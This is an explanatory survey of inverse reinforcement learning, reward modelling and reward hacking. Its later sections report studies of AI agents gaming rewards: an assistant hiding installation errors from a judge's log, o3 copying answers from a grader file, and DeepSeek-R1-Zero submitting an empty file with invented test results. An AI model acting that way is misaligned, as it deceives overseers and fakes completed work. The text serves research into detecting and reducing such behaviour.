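An observer who adopts a behavioural model makes a normative assumption that will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate identify which errors in the model are harmless. In their set-up, the observer assumes one model while the demonstrator follows another, and the observer finds a reward that would produce the demonstrator's policy under the assumed model. An error is harmless if every reward found this way has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order. The assumed model must also be able to explain every policy the demonstrator could produce, and the rewards found with it must meet the same standard when the demonstrator does follow that model.

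Skalse and Abate prove conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so the table leaves out no harmless errors:

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the person tries every action and the ones they take most often are exactly the best ones | a wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | no simple description | a wrong temperature |
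| Optimal | none | none |

Suppose a person with the Kitchen reward is distracted at Desk, where they press the better button 60% of the time, and careful in the Kitchen, where they press it 99% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality at temperature 1 infers that the better button is worth 0.4 more than the other at Desk and 4.6 more in the Kitchen. The true difference is 0.9 in both rooms. An assistant that maximizes the inferred reward still goes to the Kitchen. But that reward ranks staying at Desk forever above pacing between the rooms, while the person would prefer pacing.

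A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward. Villin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rewards learned across several environments. They also prove more generally that if a slightly different reward explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does.

An observer who assumes that an agent is optimal cannot treat any of its actions as mistakes. If the observer assumes the 71% robot is optimal, they must conclude that both buttons are equally good in each room, because the robot uses both.

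None of the three models allows for a person who is mistaken about the environment. Suppose the electrician swaps the two buttons and nobody tells the person, who keeps pressing "go" at Desk and "wait" in the Kitchen. An observer who knows about the new wiring, and assumes that the person does too, sees the person leave the Kitchen for Desk and stay there. The observer infers that the person prefers Desk, when the person actually prefers the Kitchen.

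Assuming the wrong discount factor can do similar damage. Suppose that walking to the Kitchen gives a reward of −2, each step there gives 1, and the person's discount factor is 0.5. Going to the Kitchen is then worth −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, so the person stays at Desk. An observer who knows the penalty for walking but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that a step in the Kitchen gives at most 0.22, and mistakes impatience for a lack of interest. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate call this sensitivity somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily and can find it hard to tell which one an agent used.

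In the worst case, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities produces an inferred reward that has almost nothing in common with the true one. A reward inferred in one environment can fail in a slightly different one for the same reason.

Skalse and Abate also prove that the noisy models can fail after an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy, such as an error from estimating it with limited data. They note that their proof only establishes this failure for rewards very close to zero. Someone who barely cares which room they are in might press the Kitchen button 50.1% of the time, and an observer who measures 49.9% gets the preference backwards, but an assistant that acts on this mistake does the person very little harm.

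Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Supervised Reward Inference* that Hong and colleagues found in 2023 that, for continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the behavioural model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward's parameters. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of harm, because two rewards with very different parameters can rank all policies the same way, while a small difference in parameters can change the ranking greatly.

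### Modelling known biases

One way to reduce the error is to build particular biases into the behavioural model. Evans and colleagues do this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. When the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger one but changes their mind on day 30. An agent is called naive if it doesn't foresee this change of mind and sophisticated if it does.

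In their main example, an agent walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. A naive agent who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer starts with prior probabilities for the agent's preferences, beliefs, type of discounting and level of noise, and updates all of them together.

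The observer then sees three trips. Two end at a doughnut shop, and one ends at the café, which the agent reaches by the longer route. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. When they showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% chose the café. The researchers call this a majority, but the 7-point margin of error includes an even split. Their other experiments support the model more clearly. People who already knew that the agent liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of the trip to the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. Agreement with people shows that the algorithm is built on the same normative assumptions people make, and those assumptions may be wrong. Evans and colleagues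 list finding a standard other than agreement with people as a priority for future work.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than a small error in temperature. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

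A person's bias can even make their reward easier to infer, if the observer models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. As with the soft-optimal robot, departures from optimal behaviour are informative when they depend on the reward. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues' experiments also confirm that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrink as the model improves.

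### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, meaning the way a person turns a reward into behavior. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out the reversed pair, in which the person has the opposite reward and plans to minimize it, so they also assume either that the observer knows the person's true reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

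The planner in their experiments is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. With known rewards, they train the network to predict the demonstrator's policies, then hold it fixed and adjust the reward for each new task until the network's output matches the observed policy. Without known rewards, they train the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

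They tested both methods on random 14-by-14 grids with 12 simulated demonstrators: an optimal agent, five agents with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. The score is the true reward collected by an agent that plans optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the average scores for the six noise-free demonstrators, the six noisy ones and all 12.

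| Planner the observer uses | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational agent | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network adjusted with the rewards, starting from optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network adjusted with the rewards, starting from random | 3 | 3 | 3 |
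| Exact optimal planner, without a network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helps, but that the gain is smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner scores 98% and the learned ones about 87%. The conclusion holds for most of the noise-free demonstrators, but over all 12 demonstrators combined, the exact planner does worse than both learned planners because it scores only 9% for some of the noisy demonstrators.

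The fifth row comes closest to an experimental test of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The method in that row is given neither known rewards nor a near-optimal starting point, and the rewards it infers are almost useless. Yet it correctly predicts 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions on new maps, more than any other method. The exact planner predicts only 26%, partly because many squares have several equally good moves. Choosing between these methods by how well they predict behaviour would therefore mean choosing the one that infers almost useless rewards.

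Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on tasks with known rewards to infer the reward directly from a person's behaviour, without modelling the planner and whatever the link between behaviour and reward. They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward converges to the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. Maximising this average gives the highest expected reward possible from the same evidence. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method comes close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator.

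They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. An agent trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an agent trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The method can also learn from a demonstrator who reaches for the wrong place, provided the error always follows the same rule. This is possible because the network learns from the known rewards how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to the goal.

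The method needs a lot of labelled data for hard tasks. When the demonstrator circled around a wrong position, cutting the training set to 80 tasks, with 100 labelled states per task, reduced the score for moving objects from 78% to 2%. Gaps in the labelled states sometimes led to rewards that an agent could exploit without completing the task. Schwarzer and colleagues took the true rewards from a simulator. Applying the method to real people raises a more basic problem, because someone would have to decide what each person in the training data really wanted, and this requires the normative assumptions that the method seemed to avoid.

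The guarantee also requires people to behave the same way after training as during it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning, and notes that earlier work on modelling human errors treats a person's policy as fixed. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks for extra demonstrations that target particular features of a task. A person may overlook a feature at first and attend to it once the robot asks, so the method assumes a single reward but, for each feature, a different level of rationality in each set of demonstrations. The researchers set those levels using simulated human feedback, so the result depends on how well the simulation matches real people.

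## How reward modelling uses the idea to specify an agent's goals

People can often recognise a good attempt at a task they cannot demonstrate. Reward modelling relies on this ability to train an agent. A learned function, the reward model, predicts how a person would judge the agent's behaviour, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a general method for making agents act as a user intends. The reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

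Separating the two tasks saves the user work. The reward model can score every step of training after the user has judged only a small share of them. The user also doesn't have to work out which of the agent's earlier actions led to a good result, because the reinforcement learning algorithm does that. Engineers can swap in a better algorithm and keep the reward model. If the agent misbehaves, they can check whether the reward model scored the behaviour wrongly or the agent failed to maximise a sound score.

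Leike and colleagues limited the agenda to one agent with one user and set aside the question of whose preferences should count. They presented it as a list of research questions and warned readers not to treat it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### The two assumptions

The reward modelling agenda assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, and machine learning models had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. Some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case they can only be learned.

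The agenda also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, people can train agents to do tasks that people cannot do themselves. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because anyone who can judge the answer could have given it. Leike and colleagues argue that the assumption still holds if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one. This helps only if the user can tell when an explanation is wrong.

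### The existence argument

A badly chosen reward can give an agent reasons to disable its off switch, to cause damage that the reward ignores, or to cheat when nobody is watching. Leike and colleagues hope to remove all such incentives by giving the agent the "correct" reward function, and they offer a short argument that one exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids all these problems. If H is not empty, they argue, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all produce histories in H with probability 1. Their example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. This is the indicator reward again, with a set of acceptable histories in place of a single policy's actions.

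The argument fails as stated if every policy can, by chance, produce a history outside H. Suppose the door at Desk sticks one time in five, and the user wants the robot to be in the Kitchen after one step. H is not empty, because it contains the history in which the door opens, but even the best policy produces a history in H only 80% of the time, whatever the reward.

The argument holds under the stronger premise that some policy stays in H with certainty. If the reward is 1 at every step where the history so far belongs to H, that policy has a return of 1/(1 − γ), the maximum. Any policy with a chance of leaving H has a lower expected return, so every optimal policy stays in H. A designer can often satisfy this premise by defining H by what the agent does rather than what happens to it. A history in which the robot pressed "go" but the door stuck could then count as aligned.

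If no policy can stay in H for certain, the same reward may favour a policy that is sure to leave H over one that might stay forever. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. A gambling policy has an even chance of staying in H forever and otherwise leaves at once, so it is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. A delaying policy stays in H for exactly ten steps and then always leaves, so it is worth about 6.5. The agent therefore chooses the delaying policy, which is certain to misbehave eventually. And if the agent leaves H permanently through bad luck, it earns nothing from then on whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer a small mishap to a disaster.

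The reward in this argument depends on the whole history, so it can express tasks that no Markov reward can, such as using each button in exactly one room. The agent can also lose all later reward for a single misdeed, because the misdeed stays in the history. But the reward model has to take that whole history as input. This is less demanding than it sounds for a chatbot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The state therefore already contains the history, at least until the conversation outgrows the model's context window. But an agent that changes files or sends emails also has effects that its transcript may not show.

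As with the indicator reward, nobody could write this reward down without already knowing the answer, in this case which histories belong to H. Leike and colleagues call their example trivial and do not propose writing the reward down. They rely instead on the user's feedback and on the assumption that a machine can learn intentions from it. The existence argument does very little to support that assumption, because it works for any set of histories, including terrible ones.

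They then name four conditions that matter in practice:

- The reward model needs enough capacity to represent the reward.
- It must be able to learn the reward from a reasonable amount of data.
- It must generalise correctly to histories that nobody has judged.
- The trained agent's behaviour must come close enough to H.

With unlimited data of the right kind, a lookup table would be enough, so the conditions on data and generalisation matter most. Generalisation is hard because the user judges what the agent has already done, while the reward model must also be right about behaviour the agent has not tried. Otherwise it cannot steer the agent towards good behaviour it has yet to discover, or away from bad behaviour. The example reward may fail the last condition, because an untrained agent's early attempts may all fall outside H and earn nothing, leaving it nothing to learn from. Leike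 and colleagues accept that a reward model may have to suit the agent's weaknesses as well as the user's wishes. They use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model and the reward the agent seems to follow.

### Why judgements instead of demonstrations

In their agenda, Leike and colleagues treat IRL as one form of reward modelling, in which the feedback is demonstrated behaviour. They prefer feedback in the form of judgements of the agent's behaviour, partly because demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous. Demonstrating is also less efficient than stating a wish. It is much easier to say "make me coffee every morning at 8" than to make coffee at 8 for several days as a demonstration. Demonstrators must also know how to do the task well, whereas people can judge whether a robot has done a backflip even if they can't do one themselves.

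Inferring a reward from a person's judgements also requires a behavioural model. Choosing the better of two attempts is an action, so an observer must assume how the person's reward leads to that choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation therefore applies here too, because a judge who always picks the better attempt by their own reward makes the same choices as a judge with the opposite reward who always picks the worse attempt by theirs.

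Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, still treats the user's actions as evidence but lets the user act in order to teach. It is a game in which a user and an agent both try to maximise the user's reward. They start with the same prior probabilities over possible rewards, then the user observes the actual reward and both act. The user may give up some reward early on to show the agent what to do later. This can help the agent tell apart rewards that ordinary behaviour leaves indistinguishable, but only if the prior gives those rewards some probability.

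Leike and colleagues object that this moves the problem into the prior, because a designer who could not specify a reward must now specify probabilities over rewards. They also point out that the game assumes users can observe their own reward function. If users could, an efficient strategy would be to send its parameters to the agent and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which would make the game unnecessary. Real users are not fully aware of their preferences and may find it easier to reveal them through choices.

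### What comparisons reveal

In the commonest form of reward modelling, a person looks at two clips of behaviour, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The usual behavioural model for this choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If G(A) is the total discounted reward in clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)/λ) / [ exp(G(A)/λ) + exp(G(B)/λ) ]

The temperature λ again measures how noisy the judge's choices are. The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the totals, because dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(G(A)/λ) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))/λ)). If the totals are equal, the judge picks each clip half the time.

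The Kitchen reward and the shaped reward, which pays 4.5 for walking from Desk to the Kitchen, produce the same soft-optimal robot in the original building. A judge who compares clips can tell them apart. The table shows how often a judge at temperature 1 prefers clip A:

| Clip A | Clip B | Kitchen reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: "wait" in the Kitchen | One step: "go" at Desk | 73% | 2% |
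| One step: "go" at Desk | One step: "wait" at Desk | 50% | 99% |
| Forever: go to the Kitchen and stay | Forever: stay at Desk | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Judgements of short clips distinguish the two rewards because the shaping terms have not yet cancelled. The terms cancel over complete histories that start from the same point, so both rewards then produce identical judgements.

Skalse and colleagues prove what each kind of data leaves undetermined if the observer has unlimited data and knows the temperature:

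| Data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| A soft-optimal policy | potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | the same, plus the scale of the reward and sometimes everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

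Comparisons remove S′-redistribution because the judge sees what actually happened. For example, a judge might compare a clip of the sticky door opening with a clip of it sticking. The judge has a strong preference if the rewards are 1,000 and −4,000, and none if both are zero, although the robot behaves the same way under either pair of rewards.

Comparisons of real clips, like demonstrations, give no information about transitions that cannot happen. Leike and colleagues suggest asking users about hypothetical events that the agent has never encountered, perhaps by describing the events in words.

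Short clips identify the reward almost completely only under ideal conditions. The judge must compare clips of different lengths, including an empty clip with a total of zero. If all the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals by the same amount, so the judge's choices do not reveal the constant. That constant can determine whether a robot leaves a building or stays forever. The judge must also count only the reward inside each clip. Many people would prefer the clip of "go" at Desk to the clip of "wait" because it leads to the Kitchen, and an observer who takes this preference literally would infer something like the shaped reward. Leike and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who give an agent numerical rewards often reward progress in this way.

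As with demonstrators, a judge who never makes mistakes reveals less than a noisy one. Suppose whole clips can be worth 0, 5 or 11. A perfect judge would rank them the same way if the best clip were worth 8 instead of 11, but the difference can change what an agent should do. Given a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of the best clip or nothing, the agent should gamble if the best clip is worth 11, because the gamble is then worth 5.5 on average, but not if it is worth 8. A noisy judge at temperature 1 prefers the best clip to the middle one 99.8% of the time if it is worth 11 and 95% of the time if it is worth 8, so an observer can use the frequency to infer how far apart the two clips are in value. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Asking a perfect judge to compare gambles instead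 of single clips would also reveal the distances between values, up to scale.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the judge can compare any two clips. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider judges who care about several things, such as the speed and safety of a car, and who may find neither clip better. Engineers usually discard such pairs, but Drago and colleagues keep them and add "incomparable" as a possible answer. In their model, an observer can always identify the sum of the objectives from the comparisons. With two objectives, the observer can also learn how they conflict, but not the size of the conflict or which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers, so the observer learns how much the judge likes each clip overall but not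 what the judge cares about.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

All these results assume that the judge sees the whole clip and understands it. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a judge who sees only part of each clip, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the expected total reward under that belief. Standard training treats the choices as if the judge had seen everything. With unlimited data, the reward model learns to score behaviour by how good it looks to the judge.

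In their main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program that needs it. The judge sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so a hidden failure looks the same as stopping after the driver. Relative to stopping, a visible failure costs 5, and a hidden one costs 5 + r because nobody can fix it straight away. If the judge sees a log with no mention of the second program and suspects a hidden failure with probability p, the expected cost is p(5 + r). Hiding errors therefore looks better than showing them whenever

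p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 5, a judge who suspects a 10% chance of hidden errors expects a penalty of 1, although the true penalty is 10. Training then favours the command that hides errors.

More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the second program is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after installing the driver. If the judge's suspicion is above 50%, stopping looks worse than a visible failure, because the assistant could be hiding a failure. The assistant then attempts the second installation in full view to avoid suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call making behaviour look better than it is deceptive inflation. They prove that if the log is determined entirely by what happened, and the policy that looks best to the judge is not truly the best, that policy must show overjustification, deceptive inflation or both compared with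 the best policy.

An observer who knows what the judge can see and believe may be able to correct for it. In another of the paper's examples, this recovers every total up to a constant, and small errors in the model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. The correction fails in the example above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the error-hiding command. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that it did, adding 8 to the reward for success with the command and subtracting 2 from the reward for success without it leaves every expected total the same. An agent trained on the altered reward would hide its errors. In general, the comparisons identify the totals up to a constant only if every change to the reward, other than one that shifts all the totals by the same amount, alters at least one of the judge's expected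 totals.

Recursive reward modelling is meant to help judges who cannot see or understand enough on their own. The user first trains an agent on a simple task by ordinary reward modelling, then uses it to help evaluate a more capable agent on a harder task, and repeats the process. For example, a user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel could train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters, each of which is easier than writing the book. Leike and colleagues compare the simplest version to NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check but, most experts believe, can be slow to find. Each further round corresponds to a harder class of problems. Every assistant's task must be simpler than the task it helps to judge, and the assessments must cover everything that matters, because the new agent may handle any neglected quality arbitrarily. Leike and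 colleagues left open whether mistakes by early agents would grow from one round to the next.

### A warning from Atari

Early experiments used Atari video games because each game's own score provides a true reward for comparison. In a 2018 experiment, which Leike and colleagues reproduce, Ibarz and colleagues froze the best fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward assigned by the model kept rising while the game score fell sharply.

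The original agent had trained alongside its reward model, so the user could see each new trick and correct the reward model. The frozen model received no more feedback, so the new agent could exploit its errors. The experiment shows that a reward model can be good enough for the behaviour it learned from and still fail on behaviour that another agent finds, which is why the condition on generalisation matters. Accuracy also varied across nine games, with learned rewards tracking the true score well in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

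The general name for this is reward hacking. Leike and colleagues divide it into exploiting errors in the reward and interfering with the process that computes it. They call the first kind possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling, but expect continuing feedback to help.

### How laboratories now specify goals

For some tasks, developers of language models now base the reward on an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer or running a program against a set of tests. Most tasks have no such check, and Sun and van der Schaar argue that the reward for these must come from human data, for example through a reward model trained on comparisons.

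Written principles can replace many of the human judgements. Anthropic's constitutional AI method first has a model criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles, then trains it on the revisions. A separate model then judges which of two answers follows the principles better (TDWI, 2026). These judgements are used to train a reward model, which supplies the reward for further training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that explains the reasons behind its principles, and said that the document directly shapes how its Claude models behave. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to generate training data and rank responses. People still state their intentions, but mostly in a document, and the result depends on how a model interprets it.

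A rubric is a more specific kind of written goal. Each question has its own list of weighted criteria, such as "mentions the maximum dose", and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train language models on tasks without verifiable answers.

### How agents exploit these rewards

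Learned reward models can still be exploited. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that when training on a learned reward model continues past a certain point, the reward according to a more trusted model starts to fall. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight newer open-source reward models on pairs of answers designed to expose reward hacking, and found severe failures in some categories. A language model can raise its score by writing longer or more polished answers that are no more accurate. Editing the reward models' last layer, without retraining them, made them prefer the better answer 21.1 percentage points more often in the targeted categories.

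*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple account of what goes wrong. It writes a judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + noise

where the bias covers tendencies such as favouring long or flattering answers. Like a human demonstrator's biases, the judge's do not average out, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias term while the true reward stands still.

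Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this directly. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either a weak or a strong language model as the judge. Three stronger models then checked the results. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit, and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected:

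| Judge during training | Agreement with the checkers before training | Rejected credits, medical | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% medical, 76% science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On ordinary medical answers, the weak judge was right about five criteria out of six, but by the end of training, most of the new credit it gave to medical answers was wrong. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be during training, because training pushes the model towards answers that the judge gets wrong. An outside benchmark confirmed the damage in the medical runs. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it kept improving. Larger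 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with the weak medical judge.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes.

Even the strong judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but equally capable judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. This looks like the neglect of unmeasured qualities that Leike and colleagues had warned about, although the evidence for the cause is only a correlation.

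Other papers propose ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, and rates of 30–50% work best. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. In creative writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that a model trained on its own rubric-based judgements inserted meaningless symbols into its stories and repeated phrases more, with its repetition score rising from 11.5 to 13.6. Gradually changing the rubrics and comparing stories in pairs reduced the score to 7.5. The judge missed faults that a human reader would notice at once, even though judging a story may well be easier than writing one.

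Automatic checks avoid a judge's biases, but agents can exploit them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on office-style computing tasks that had an honest solution and a shortcut. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records, but found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked its submission and saw that the script never opened the trained model the task required. It submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented test results.

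The rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but was then trained mainly on supervised examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Securing the environment, for example by removing access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 88% without reducing the success rate.

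Developers can also change the training itself to reduce hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies and found that two reduced hacking while preserving honest performance. One applied a fixed penalty whenever the system detected a hack, and the other removed hacked solutions from the examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning. All the remedies tested require some access to the true reward or some way to recognise a hack, so somebody must still be able to tell which histories belong in H.

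Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. Without training on the task, leading models earned high visible rewards but neglected the hidden goal, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. The paper concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of capable models optimising imperfect goals. However, an agent that sees only the visible reward has no reason to learn the hidden goal, so the failure of reinforcement learning is expected and does not show that better feedback would fail too.

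The newest models differ too much for capability alone to explain how often they hack their rewards. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published tests of leading models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can evidently make hacking rare in tests like these, but the rates may not carry over to harder work. In Thaman's experiments, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often when the tasks became harder.

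## The reward an agent was given and the reward it appears to follow

When a language model exploits a badly written rubric, it is earning the reward its developers gave it, so the fault is in the reward. An agent can also misbehave under a correct reward, because training may produce a policy that does not maximise it. Leike and colleagues call this problem the reward-result gap and define it as the difference between the reward model and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the trained agent's policy.

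### How the gap arises

Rewards may be too rare for the agent to learn from, badly shaped, or of the wrong order of magnitude. Training may stall because engineers chose poor settings. An agent that trained well may still fail when it meets new conditions or inputs that an adversary designed to mislead it. An agent may also explore too little, and Leike and colleagues cite proofs that this can cause even one that reasons perfectly from its prior beliefs to miss the best policy.

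Suppose engineers train a robot on the Kitchen reward, and the robot starts at Desk. It expects a reward of 0 from either button, tries "wait" first, and repeats its last press unless it has a reason to change. It receives 0, as expected, so it never presses "go" and never learns that the Kitchen gives a reward. An observer who assumes that the robot is optimal and that the reward depends only on the room concludes that Desk is at least as good as the Kitchen.

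In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind drew a broader distinction among three specifications. According to Analytics India Magazine, the ideal specification is what the designers wish for, the design specification is the blueprint they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is the system's behaviour. A reward recovered from the agent's policy is one way to write down the revealed specification. Reward hacking exposes a difference between the ideal and design specifications, while the reward-result gap is the difference between the design and revealed specifications.

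### Comparing one reward with a whole set

Leike and colleagues' definition treats the recovered reward as a single function, but perfect IRL returns a set of functions. For example, a robot perfectly trained on the Kitchen reward goes to the Kitchen and stays there. There should be no gap between the reward it was given and the reward recovered from its policy, and there is none if the observer picks the Kitchen reward from the set. But a reward of zero everywhere also fits the policy, and picking that one would create a gap. The definition therefore needs either a rule for choosing from the set or a measure of distance under which the choice doesn't matter.

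Subtracting one table of rewards from the other is a poor way to compare them, because very different tables can rank all policies identically and similar ones can rank them in opposite orders. One can instead train a new agent on the recovered reward and score the agent by the original reward. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that this takes a lot of computation, and that if the new agent does badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault.

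Their measure, whose name stands for "standardised reward comparison", is a general version of the distance between rewards described earlier. The first step removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One way to do this is to choose any policy π, calculate its values V under the reward R, and replace the reward with

c(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] − V(s)

The first step computes how much the agent gains or loses by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. The second step divides these numbers by their overall size, such as the square root of the sum of their squares, so that scaling no longer matters. If they are all zero, they stay zero. The third step measures the ordinary distance between the results for the two reward functions.

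The table shows the results of these steps in the two-room building, where the policy π is to go to the Kitchen and stay there. The result for the observed buttons is always 0, so the table lists only the other two buttons. The fined reward is the Kitchen reward with −1 for pressing "go" in the Kitchen, and the Desk reward gives 1 for each step at Desk.

| Reward | Step 1: Desk, wait | Step 1: Kitchen, go | After step 2 | Distance from the Kitchen reward |
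|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.71, −0.71 | 0 |
| Shaped | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.71, −0.71 | 0 |
| Indicator | −1 | −1 | −0.71, −0.71 | 0 |
| Fined | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.30, −0.96 | 0.48 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
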